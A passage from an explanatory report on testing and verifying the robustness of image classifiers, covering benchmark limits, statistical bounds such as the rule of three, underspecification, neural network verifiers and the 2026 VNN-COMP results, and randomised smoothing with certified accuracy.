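The 82% limit is an estimate, and the true limit could be higher. Zhang and Evans could not examine every possible set E, so their program built one step by step from small cubes around images. A better search might find a set with fewer images near it, which would raise the limit. The limit also applies only to networks that misclassify at least 8% of unaltered images, so it does not cover Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which misclassifies 6.3%, or Wu and colleagues', which misclassifies 4.2%. It is a coincidence that people's 90.46% is close to the 90% that Zhang and Evans obtained without labels, because the first figure describes how people read a particular set of altered pictures and the second describes how close together the test images lie.

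Zhang and Evans suggest that ambiguous images may be a more basic cause of vulnerability than the closeness of images to each other, but one of their experiments limits how much of the present problem this can explain. They let a robust network decline to answer on the 2% of test images with the highest label uncertainty. Its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, close to the 60.7% it would have reached if it had failed on all the excluded images. The network is therefore very likely to fail on ambiguous images. But these 200 images account for only about 170 of its roughly 4,050 failures, and most of the other failures are on images that people recognise easily before the attack.

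### Are the perturbations realistic?

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* bases its argument that the 8/255 limit is unrealistically strong on detection experiments, which multiply an attack's success rate by the share of altered images that a detector misses. The detector measures how much fine and coarse detail each image contains, then classifies the image as altered or unaltered. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, but one version of the detector caught every altered image, so none of the attacks would have succeeded. The same version missed 53% of the images altered by the DeepFool attack and 43% of those altered by the Carlini and Wagner attack.

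This is a reasonable objection to using the score to forecast real attacks, but the experiments don't show that robustness at 8/255 is unimportant. The attacked network had no defence against perturbations. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for changes just large enough to fool a network, and very small changes are enough to fool an undefended one. AutoAttack's gradient searches may use the whole allowance even when a smaller change would work, and this may make its images easy to detect.

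The attacks used to test the detector were also not designed to evade it. An attacker who knew how it worked could search for a perturbation that fools both the network and the detector, and many earlier defences failed against attacks designed for them. The detector would also reject some unaltered images from ordinary users. Its reported F1 score of 96.3% with no missed attacks implies about 77 false alarms for every 1,000 altered images it caught. If the test contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, the detector wrongly rejected nearly 8% of the unaltered ones.

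A program's ability to detect attacked images easily does not show that people see a different class in them. The detection experiments have been used to suggest that AutoAttack pushes images beyond reasonable class boundaries, but no people classified the images. Bartoldson and colleagues' study is better evidence on this point, and it suggests that the true class changes for a minority of the test set.

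Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient. A network that passes a test of it may still fail when someone rotates an object or changes the colours. Failing the test does show a definite weakness, provided that the altered image still shows its labelled class. They add that training for this kind of robustness has proved useful for other purposes, such as adapting a network to a new task and making its decisions easier to interpret.

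The objection about image size is harder to answer. The detector missed 11% of AutoAttack's images on a version of ImageNet reduced to 32 pixels but only 4% at 64 pixels, so results on tiny images may not carry over to larger ones. RobustBench has a separate ImageNet leaderboard, where Amini and colleagues raised the record from 59.56% to 62.12%. Wu and colleagues point out that transformers, a design from language processing, led on ImageNet, while the older WideResNet design led on CIFAR-10. They suspected that transformers needed more training images than CIFAR-10 provides. After they added 50 million generated images and trained for longer, a transformer beat the best WideResNet then on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard by 3.9 points, so the earlier ranking on small images had depended partly on how much training data each design received.

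## What a finite test can show about a robustness property

A leaderboard score describes what happened on a fixed set of images. People who rely on it usually want to know something about images outside that set, for example that a network will still recognise road signs in the rain, or that no small change to a photograph can alter its answer. A robustness property is an exact statement of this kind, which specifies the changes to an input that a network must withstand, and how. Concluding that a network has property P because it scores well takes four premises:

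1. The labels are right.
2. The test items represent the inputs that P covers.
3. The scoring rule tests P itself, and not something that merely tends to accompany it.
4. There are enough items.

If any of them fails, the conclusion can be false even when the score is accurate. The number of items needed depends mainly on the content of P.

### Three forms of property

| Form | Example | What a finite test can do |
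|---|---|---|
| No failure anywhere in a set | No change within 8/255 alters the prediction for this photograph | Refute it with one failure, but not establish it unless the test covers the whole set |
| Failure rate below p under a stated distribution | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 random changes within 8/255 alter the prediction | Support or reject it at a stated confidence |
| Average accuracy above a level | The network classifies at least 60% of blurred photographs correctly | Support or reject it at a stated confidence |

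Research on adversarial perturbations usually concerns the no-failure form. One example is robust correctness on a single photograph, which *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) calls local robustness.

These regions are too large to check one input at a time. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 settings within 8/255, which gives the roughly 10^3,780 variants mentioned earlier. A computer that had checked a billion variants per second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about 4 × 10^26 of them. Random sampling doesn't help either, because a single bad variant makes the property false but would almost never turn up in a sample. Shafique, Naseer and colleagues (2021) write in *Robust Machine Learning Systems* that the guarantees from testing cover only the data tested, while a proof can cover an entire region.

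Small sets are an exception. If P requires only that the prediction stay the same when a photograph is moved by up to three pixels horizontally and vertically, there are 7 × 7 = 49 versions, including the original. A program can try them all, and the result is as good as a proof for that photograph.

Robust accuracy combines two of the forms, since it counts an image as a success only if no perturbation within the limit causes a failure, and then averages over images. Suppose AutoAttack, the standard sequence of searches, finds no damaging perturbation for 75% of the test images. This is good evidence that it would also find none for about 75% of new images of the same kind, but it is not evidence that none exists for those images. The result also doesn't give a failure rate within the limit, because AutoAttack's perturbations are not random draws from a stated distribution.

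### The rule of three

A failure rate is easier to test. Suppose a network fails on a share p of the inputs from some distribution, and a tester draws n inputs independently. The network passes each trial with probability 1 − p, so it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the complement of this formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, for the probability that a program fails at least once. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set the probability of a clean run to 5% and solve for p:

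(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is very accurate when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If a network passes 10,000 independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 0.03% at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser margin of 1.4 percentage points for the same number of trials. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Showing that a network fails on fewer than one input in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

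The 95% refers to the method: if the failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer to calculate the probability that a program will keep working. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no information about that rate. After t₀ hours of testing without a failure,

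probability of at least t more hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 95% chance of lasting another 53. An observer who trusted the program beforehand would get higher numbers, but mostly because of that trust. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but is willing to test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

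Both calculations require trials that resemble the program's future use. The rule of three also requires the trials to be independent, and 10,000 consecutive frames from a car's camera may amount to only a few dozen different scenes. The count has to start again after a repair. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to become confident it hasn't is another long run without failures. Retraining a network can change its answer to any input, so the count has to start again after retraining too.

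### A hundred false alarms for one real failure

Wrong labels can make a low failure rate impossible to detect. Suppose a network's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the test has 10,000 items, 1% of them with wrong labels. The network should produce about one real failure and, if it never repeats a wrong label, also be marked wrong on about 100 items it answered correctly. The tester sees about 101 failures and can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1.2%, which is 40 times the bound from a run with no failures.

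A larger test doesn't help if its labels are equally bad. With a million items, the tester would see about 10,100 failures, of which 100 are real, and the measured failure rate would settle near 1.01%.

People could recheck the 101 apparent failures, which takes little work and would find the real one. But they would miss every case where the network repeats a wrong label, because the test counts those as successes. If the network repeats ten of the 100 wrong labels, it has ten more real failures, and its true failure rate is 11 in 10,000. Finding those ten means checking the nearly 10,000 items that the network passed.

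A test can therefore show a low failure rate directly only if its share of wrong labels is well below that rate. Of the ten test sets that Northcutt and colleagues examined, MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had the lowest share of wrong labels, at least 0.15%. That is still 15 times as high as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

Tests of stability avoid this problem because they compare two predictions and don't use the label. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe one such measure, the maximal safe radius, which is the largest distance within which the network gives every input the same class as the original. If a tester applies 10,000 random changes to the photograph of a tiger that ImageNet labels "tiger cat", and none changes the prediction, then at 95% confidence fewer than 3 in 10,000 such changes would do so, whether or not the label is correct.

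A network can still pass such a test by giving the same wrong answer every time.

### Failures too rare to sample

Plain random sampling becomes impractical when failures are very rare. If one random change in 10¹² alters a prediction, a tester needs about a trillion trials to expect a single failure. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, reduced the work by measuring how close each trial comes to failing. They define

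s(x) = (highest score of any other class) − (score of the original class)

where the original class is the network's own prediction for the unaltered image, so the method needs no label. The prediction survives while s is negative, and a failure occurs when s reaches 0.

Their program uses a technique called multi-level splitting. It draws 10,000 random perturbations and keeps the 1,000 with the highest s. The lowest value among those 1,000 becomes the first level, L₁, which about a tenth of all perturbations reach. The program then copies the survivors until it has 10,000 again and moves each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take s below L₁. This produces a varied new sample of perturbations above L₁. The best tenth of these sets the next level, and the program continues until the level reaches 0. The failure probability is the product of the shares that pass:

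P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ L_K₋₁)

If a tenth of the samples pass each of K = 12 levels, the probability is 10⁻¹². Each level takes ten million evaluations of the network, so the total is roughly 120 million instead of a trillion.

Webb and colleagues tested the splitting method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had written 500 no-failure properties for it, and exact verification had shown that 172 were false. Plain sampling with ten billion draws per property found no failure for eight of these. By the rule of three, each of those eight runs supports a failure rate below 3 in ten billion, even though a failure existed. The splitting method found a failure for all 172 false properties and none for the 328 true ones. A typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

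On larger networks, including one with about two million parameters, the estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare. The researchers also tracked a network for handwritten digits as they trained it to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value. Its resistance to changes of up to 0.2 improved, but its resistance to changes of up to 0.3 began to fall after about 20 passes through the training data. A result at one limit therefore may not hold at a wider one.

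A network with no failures would keep the method running forever, so the program stops and reports zero once the estimated failure rate drops below a chosen threshold. For the digits, the threshold was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Even a failure rate this small can leave many failures, because there are more than 10^109 possible perturbations. If a share of 10⁻¹⁰⁹ of the 10^3,780 variants of a CIFAR-10 image caused errors, there would be 10^3,671 damaging variants. Webb and colleagues accept that their method may miss failures that an adversary could look for, and recommend it where inputs arise by chance.

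An estimate of zero is also weaker evidence than a set of independent trials with no failures, because it relies on the random steps exploring the whole region above each level. If the failures lie in an isolated pocket far from every surviving sample, the program can climb towards the wrong place and stop. CIFAR-10 images needed more steps than the digits for similar accuracy, which suggests that this exploration gets harder as inputs get larger. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) classifies results of this type as statistical guarantees, which come with an error tolerance and are used where a mathematical proof is hard to obtain.

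### Life-critical software

Aviation engineers encountered the limits of testing well before anyone proposed using neural networks in aircraft. They most often quote a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating this failure rate at 95% confidence takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

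Butler and Finelli of NASA made a similar calculation for a system whose maximum allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but they write that budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

Engineers who try to reach such low rates by fixing every fault they find tend to get diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a command and control system whose developers did this. The estimated average time to the next failure was 1/22 of the total testing time after 40 failures, and 1/70 after 130. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

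Another idea is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions processed a million inputs each and failed on average on 0.07% of them. Two versions with that failure rate would fail together about once in two million inputs if their failures were independent. Joint failures were far more common than independence predicts, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Neural networks have the same weakness. The 66 classifiers in Guo's study all missed the recorded label of about 700 correctly labelled ImageNet photographs, which would practically never happen if they erred independently.

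These figures describe an extreme case. Butler and Finelli's flight control system receives ten inputs per second, so its failure rate per input must be below 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If a system received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would fall from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. With one input a month, it would fall to 16 days.

A network that reads medical scans is closer to these slow systems, because it may process scans from only a few hundred patients a day, though each takes it a fraction of a second. But Butler and Finelli add that someone must decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than running the program. For a scan, this may require several specialists or a biopsy, in which case labeling, rather than computing time, limits the size of the test.

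People disagree about whether the reliability of critical software can be measured. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating the most critical systems, but also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

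The disagreement is mostly about where the practical limit lies. Littlewood and Strigini themselves say that testing can often measure modest levels of reliability accurately. A tester can show a failure rate below 1% with 300 trials without a failure, if those trials represent real use and are judged correctly.

### Equal scores, different networks

Even a very large test with perfect labels shows little about inputs unlike those in the test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied one reason for this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The held-out test can't distinguish these models, so arbitrary details, such as the network's random initial weights, determine which one the developers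 get.

One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. The growth rate is 0.3 per day both with β = 0.5 and D = 5 and with β = 0.35 and D = 20, so the two versions fit the early data equally well. But about 23% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version, and about 58% in the second. More case counts from the same early weeks would hardly help distinguish them.

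D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seeds. Their accuracy on the validation images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On one stress test, the most heavily pixelated images in ImageNet-C, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. If the stress test results follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 such networks would typically differ by about 11 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of how well it would do on the corrupted ones.

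The spread on the pixelated images is too large to be due to chance. If each network's errors had fallen at random over the 50,000 images, the standard deviation would have been at most 0.2 points. The spread varied greatly between stress tests, and was only 0.2 points on ObjectNet, whose photographs show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Two copies still gave different answers for 51% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 16% of the ImageNet ones. In many of the ObjectNet disagreements, both copies were probably wrong, since their accuracy there averaged only 26%.

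A larger network that was first trained on 300 million other images was more accurate on every stress test, but its results also depended on the random numbers. Across 30 copies, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.9 points on images with reduced contrast and 0.1 points on ordinary images.

Underspecification differs from a flaw in the data that every network would learn. D'Amour and colleagues mention a program for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Retraining it on the same photographs would probably produce the same fault, because the marks help predict the labels. When a training procedure is underspecified, some of the networks it produces may behave well on the new inputs, but the developers cannot identify them from the ordinary score.

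A medical example shows what can go wrong when the test items do not represent the inputs that P covers. The researchers trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, again changing only the random numbers in the last stage of training. They tested the copies on 3,712 photographs from the usual sources and on 287 from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Performance varied more between the copies on the new camera, by more than the smaller sample would explain (p = 0.007). The researchers also compared the calibration of two copies, which is how well the stated probabilities match the actual share of patients with the disease. The two were nearly identical on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the fifth, a difference that testing thousands more photographs from the familiar cameras would not have revealed.

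A benchmark's scoring rule can fail to test P. Suppose P is the property that a skin-disease network works about equally well on all skin types, and the benchmark reports accuracy over all patients. In D'Amour and colleagues' test set, 109 cases, or 2.7%, came from patients with type V skin, one of the darker types on a six-point scale. If accuracy on these patients dropped by 50 percentage points, the overall score would fall by only 1.3 points. Scoring each skin type separately would test the right property, but 109 cases are too few because the margin of error is about 13 points.

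The researchers' own results for skin types are weak evidence. Accuracy within some types varied more between the ten copies than overall accuracy did, but chance could explain this for three of the four types they examined. For the fourth, the p-value was 0.03, and the probability of getting at least one value this low by chance in four such tests is about 11%. The researchers call these results exploratory.

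Text networks showed a clearer effect. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 copies of a language model to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and all of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then tested each copy on sentences where the usual gender of people in a profession could mislead it. The correlation between a copy's preferences and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. They also reproduced other groups' findings that identically trained language models differ on tests designed to expose shortcuts. All these models date from 2020 or before, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

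The result of a stress test therefore applies only to the trained network that was tested, not to the procedure that produced it. If a hospital's supplier retrains its program with new random numbers, the earlier result no longer covers the program in use, even if the ordinary score is unchanged. Repeated success is some evidence about the procedure. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded all n times it was tried. An observer who began with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If ten training runs have produced ten robust networks, that probability is 92%. Reaching 99% would take 98 successful runs, each with its own stress test.

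## Proofs of robustness and their dependence on labels

Verification means finding either a mathematical proof that a network has a stated property or a counterexample. The programs that do this, called verifiers, use the formulas inside the network as well as its outputs. Like a stress test, a proof applies to only one trained network, but it can cover every input in a set of any size.

### Carrying intervals through a network

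The simplest method replaces every number in the network's calculation with a range. Most units in an image classifier compute a weighted sum and then turn any negative result into 0. Engineers call such a unit a ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit") and write it as max(0, …). Suppose that a tiny network has one input, x, and one ReLU, and that its margin is

margin = 2 · max(0, x − 0.5) − 0.5

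The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class, so the prediction stays the same as long as the margin is positive. At the original input, x = 1, the margin is 0.5. If x may change by up to 0.1 in either direction, the ranges are:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| x − 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| max(0, x − 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 · max(0, x − 0.5) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
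| margin | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The margin can't fall below 0.3, so no allowed change to the input can alter the predicted class. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs and uses no label.

The ranges are exact here because x appears only once. In a real network, the same input reaches many units, and interval arithmetic treats the ranges of those units as unrelated. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build some of their test networks around a pair of ReLUs that exposes this weakness. In a small version, s is a number between −1 and 1, and the network computes

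d = max(0, s + 0.1) − max(0, s − 0.1)

The difference d always lies between 0 and 0.2. Interval arithmetic gives the first term a range of 0 to 1.1 and the second a range of 0 to 0.9, so it puts d between −0.9 and 1.1. The lower end combines the first unit's value at s = −1 with the second unit's value at s = 1, which no single input can produce. If the margin is d + 0.1, it is always at least 0.1, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.8, so the proof fails.

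Each further layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Suppose a layer turns two numbers a and b into a + b and a − b, and all values stay positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. Two such layers produce 2a and 2b, which doubles the width of each range. Interval arithmetic quadruples it, because the second layer treats a + b and a − b as unrelated. After 20 layers, the computed ranges are 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times too wide. The error can be even larger in real networks. For 16 problems on networks that read handwritten digits, Troxell and colleagues found that the interval bound was below the smallest margin they could find, and that the gap was at least 200,000 times that margin.

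A failed interval proof therefore doesn't show that a network is vulnerable.

### Splitting the problem into cases

Most current verifiers first tighten the bounds by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines that are functions of its input, instead of between two fixed numbers. This preserves some information about how the units depend on each other. For the pair of ReLUs above, the best such lines raise the lower bound on d from −0.9 to about −0.4, which is still too low to prove that d + 0.1 is positive.

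A complete method always finds a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. It uses the fact that a ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs 0. Once the verifier fixes which of the two happens at every unit, the network becomes a simple linear formula. The pair gives four cases:

| s + 0.1 | s − 0.1 | Possible values of s | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 0.1 to 1 | 0.2 |
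| positive | negative | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| negative | negative | −1 to −0.1 | 0 |
| negative | positive | none | – |

In every possible case d is at least 0, which proves that the margin is at least 0.1. But n such units give up to 2ⁿ cases, so 300 units can give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of these cases individually. A ReLU whose input can't change sign within the allowed range needs no split, and a positive lower bound on the margin across a group of cases proves robustness for all of them at once.

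In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a complete method based on the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) describes Marabou, a later program of the same type. Marabou writes the network's weighted sums as linear constraints and adds a special constraint for each ReLU. It then searches for values that satisfy all of these constraints and break the property, repairing one value that violates a constraint at each step. Any such values are a counterexample, and showing that none exist proves the property.

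Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a group of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. The competition allows 116 seconds per check.

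The leading verifiers now combine linear bounds with splitting and run on graphics processors. They compute a bound for the whole problem, split the problem if the bound is too loose, and repeat this for each part. Some other tools record which combinations of active units led to a contradiction, so they can skip similar ones. Others pass geometric shapes through the network, using shapes that preserve some of the relations between units. A verifier can also split the input ranges, which works well for five inputs but badly for the thousands in an image.

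### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer scores zero, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The best tool on each benchmark then scores 100 and the others score proportionally, so that benchmarks with many problems don't dominate. The table shows the top four and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that came ninth.

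| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | none listed |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN solved roughly nine in ten of the problems. Vibecheck came close behind, although its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

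SuperSimple runs an ordinary gradient search for a counterexample and, if that fails, tries linear bounds without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. It handled 17 benchmarks to the winner's 24, but that should have reduced both counts. Simple methods thus find most of the failures that the best tools find, but proving robustness takes much more sophisticated software.

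The networks in the competition range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. The largest is VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, but its size is misleading because it has only 18 problems, some of which allow changes to just one pixel. The classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Two vision transformers have only about 70,000 each, because the people who proposed them shrank the design to make verification feasible. Even then, the perturbation limit is 1/255 and the networks classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. By comparison, the largest robust CIFAR-10 networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained have hundreds of millions of parameters.

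The share of problems solved is weak evidence about networks in general, because proposers often remove problems that a basic method can already solve, and some also remove those where an attack succeeds. The entrants then vote on which benchmarks belong in the main track.

### Checking the verifiers

A claimed proof is much harder to check than a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. When two tools in the competition give conflicting results, the one that reports a failure has to produce a valid counterexample, which shows that the other tool's result is wrong. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof goes unnoticed.

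Rounding complicates even the checking of counterexamples. Before 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that lay slightly outside the allowed range, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the input must obey the limits exactly. If the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but its counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues add that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas the running network rounds its results. The network can therefore classify inputs very close to a class boundary differently from what was proved.

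Troxell and colleagues argue that verification benchmarks have a label problem of their own, because nobody generally knows the right answer to each problem. They constructed 225 problems for which the right answer is "robust". One method adds this first layer to a network:

z = t + max(0, 0.9 − x) + max(0, x − 1.1)

For every x between 0.9 and 1.1, both ReLUs output 0 and z equals the constant t. The rest of the network, however large, receives the same number each time, so its output can't change. Another method calculates the smallest perturbation that can fool a small network and sets the limit just below that size, for instance at 99.9% of it.

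Troxell and colleagues gave the problems to five leading verifiers. α,β-CROWN proved 193 of them and PyRAT 160, and neither returned a false result. Marabou reported counterexamples for five problems, NeuralSAT for two and nnenum for one, although none exist. The researchers attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. On the remaining problems, the verifiers ran out of time or didn't support the operations used.

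They found a more dangerous fault by testing networks they knew to be vulnerable. To prove that a picture of a cat stays a "cat", a verifier has to rule out every other class. Under certain settings, one popular open-source verifier checked the classes in turn but reported only the last result. If an allowed change could turn "cat" into "dog" but not into "truck", and "truck" came last, the verifier would report the network as robust. Its developers have since fixed the bug. A vote among verifiers might not have caught it, since a false proof looks the same as a correct one.

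Some of the known answers are less certain than others. For 22 problems with polynomial networks, the proof holds only if the class boundary lies entirely outside the allowed range. Troxell and colleagues checked this with a numerical search from 50 starting points, which could have missed a point where the boundary enters the range, just as an adversarial attack can miss an adversarial example. This uncertainty doesn't affect the bug, which anyone can confirm from the program's logic.

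The competition already includes some problems with known answers. One benchmark turns 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks, and another contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. Ladner and colleagues also name a longer-term goal of requiring each verifier to write out its proof so that another program can check it.

### Randomised smoothing

Researchers who want guarantees for networks too large for these verifiers often use randomised smoothing, which needs only the network's answers. It classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the class that comes up most often. The noise added to each value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives the leading class. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the smoothed prediction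 can't change under any perturbation shorter than

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The length of a perturbation is √(Σ δⱼ²), and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

The formula comes from a worst case. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. It does most damage if a flat boundary at right angles to δ separates the copies that receive the leading class from all the others, and the shift moves the cloud straight towards it. The leading class's probability then falls to

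Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − length of δ / σ)

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 can lower the probability from 99% to no less than 91%, and one of length 1 can lower it to no less than 63%. At length 1.16, the probability could fall to 50%, and another class could then be equally likely.

This radius limits the total length of the change, while 8/255 limits each value separately. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by the same amount, a length of 1.16 allows about 5/255 each. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, it allows less than 1/255. The same radius therefore protects much less against small changes everywhere in a large image, though it covers larger changes to a few pixels.

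Nobody knows p exactly, so the tester estimates a lower bound from a sample and uses that in the formula. If all of 10,000 noisy copies receive the same class, p is above 99.97% by the rule of three, at 95% confidence, and the radius is about 1.72. A million unanimous copies raise it only to about 2.26. The 95% confidence applies to each photograph separately, so with 10,000 photographs, up to 500 guarantees could be wrong on average. At 99.9% confidence, that limit drops to ten.

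The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. A company that proves a radius this way but then runs the original network once per image to save time has no guarantee for that network. More noise increases the radius for a given p but makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers both p and the accuracy.

### Certified accuracy

Verifiers and randomised smoothing can both establish stability without a label. Labels come back in when researchers add up the results over a test set. Certified accuracy is the share of test items for which the prediction matches the label and is guaranteed stable:

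certified accuracy = (1/n) · Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f is guaranteed stable at xᵢ]

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a proof gives a lower bound, called certified accuracy. Some items remain undecided because the verifier can neither prove that the network is robust on them nor show that it is not. One of the competition's benchmarks includes these figures for four CIFAR-10 networks, which α,β-CROWN checked for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The last column adds the undecided share to the certified accuracy.

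| Limit | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |
| 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5–36.8% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6–35.9% |

At 8/255 the verifier decided almost every image, so the low scores reflect the networks' real vulnerability. At 2/255 the wide network has the lower certified accuracy but may be the more robust, because the verifier ran out of time on one image in seven.

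The RobustBench record of 75.28% at 8/255 is more than twice the certified figure here, but it comes without a guarantee. The record-holding network also classifies far more unaltered images correctly. The networks in the table were trained with a method designed to keep interval bounds tight, which makes proofs easier but greatly reduces accuracy.

Wrong labels affect certified accuracy in the same way as robust accuracy. For the tiger that ImageNet labels "tiger cat", a proof that a network always answers "tiger cat" counts towards its certified accuracy even though that answer is wrong, while an equally good proof for "tiger" does not count.

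Suppose that a network has a certified accuracy of 60%, that 10% of the labels are wrong, and that each item has one right answer. If the network's predictions match every wrong label and are provably stable, then only 50% of its predictions are both right and provably stable. If its predictions are right and provably stable on every mislabelled item, the true share is 70%. On CIFAR-10, where fewer than 1% of the labels differ from most people's answer, label errors could change the score by at most one percentage point. The change could be much larger on ImageNet.

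A proof that a prediction is stable remains valid when someone corrects the image's label, so updating the score should only require comparing the prediction with the new label. But testers usually skip images whose prediction doesn't match the label, because these can't count towards certified accuracy. If a skipped image's label is later corrected to match the prediction, there is no proof to count. Testers could avoid this by verifying every prediction and reporting the share of stable ones separately, though this would take more computing time.

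### Choosing the allowed changes

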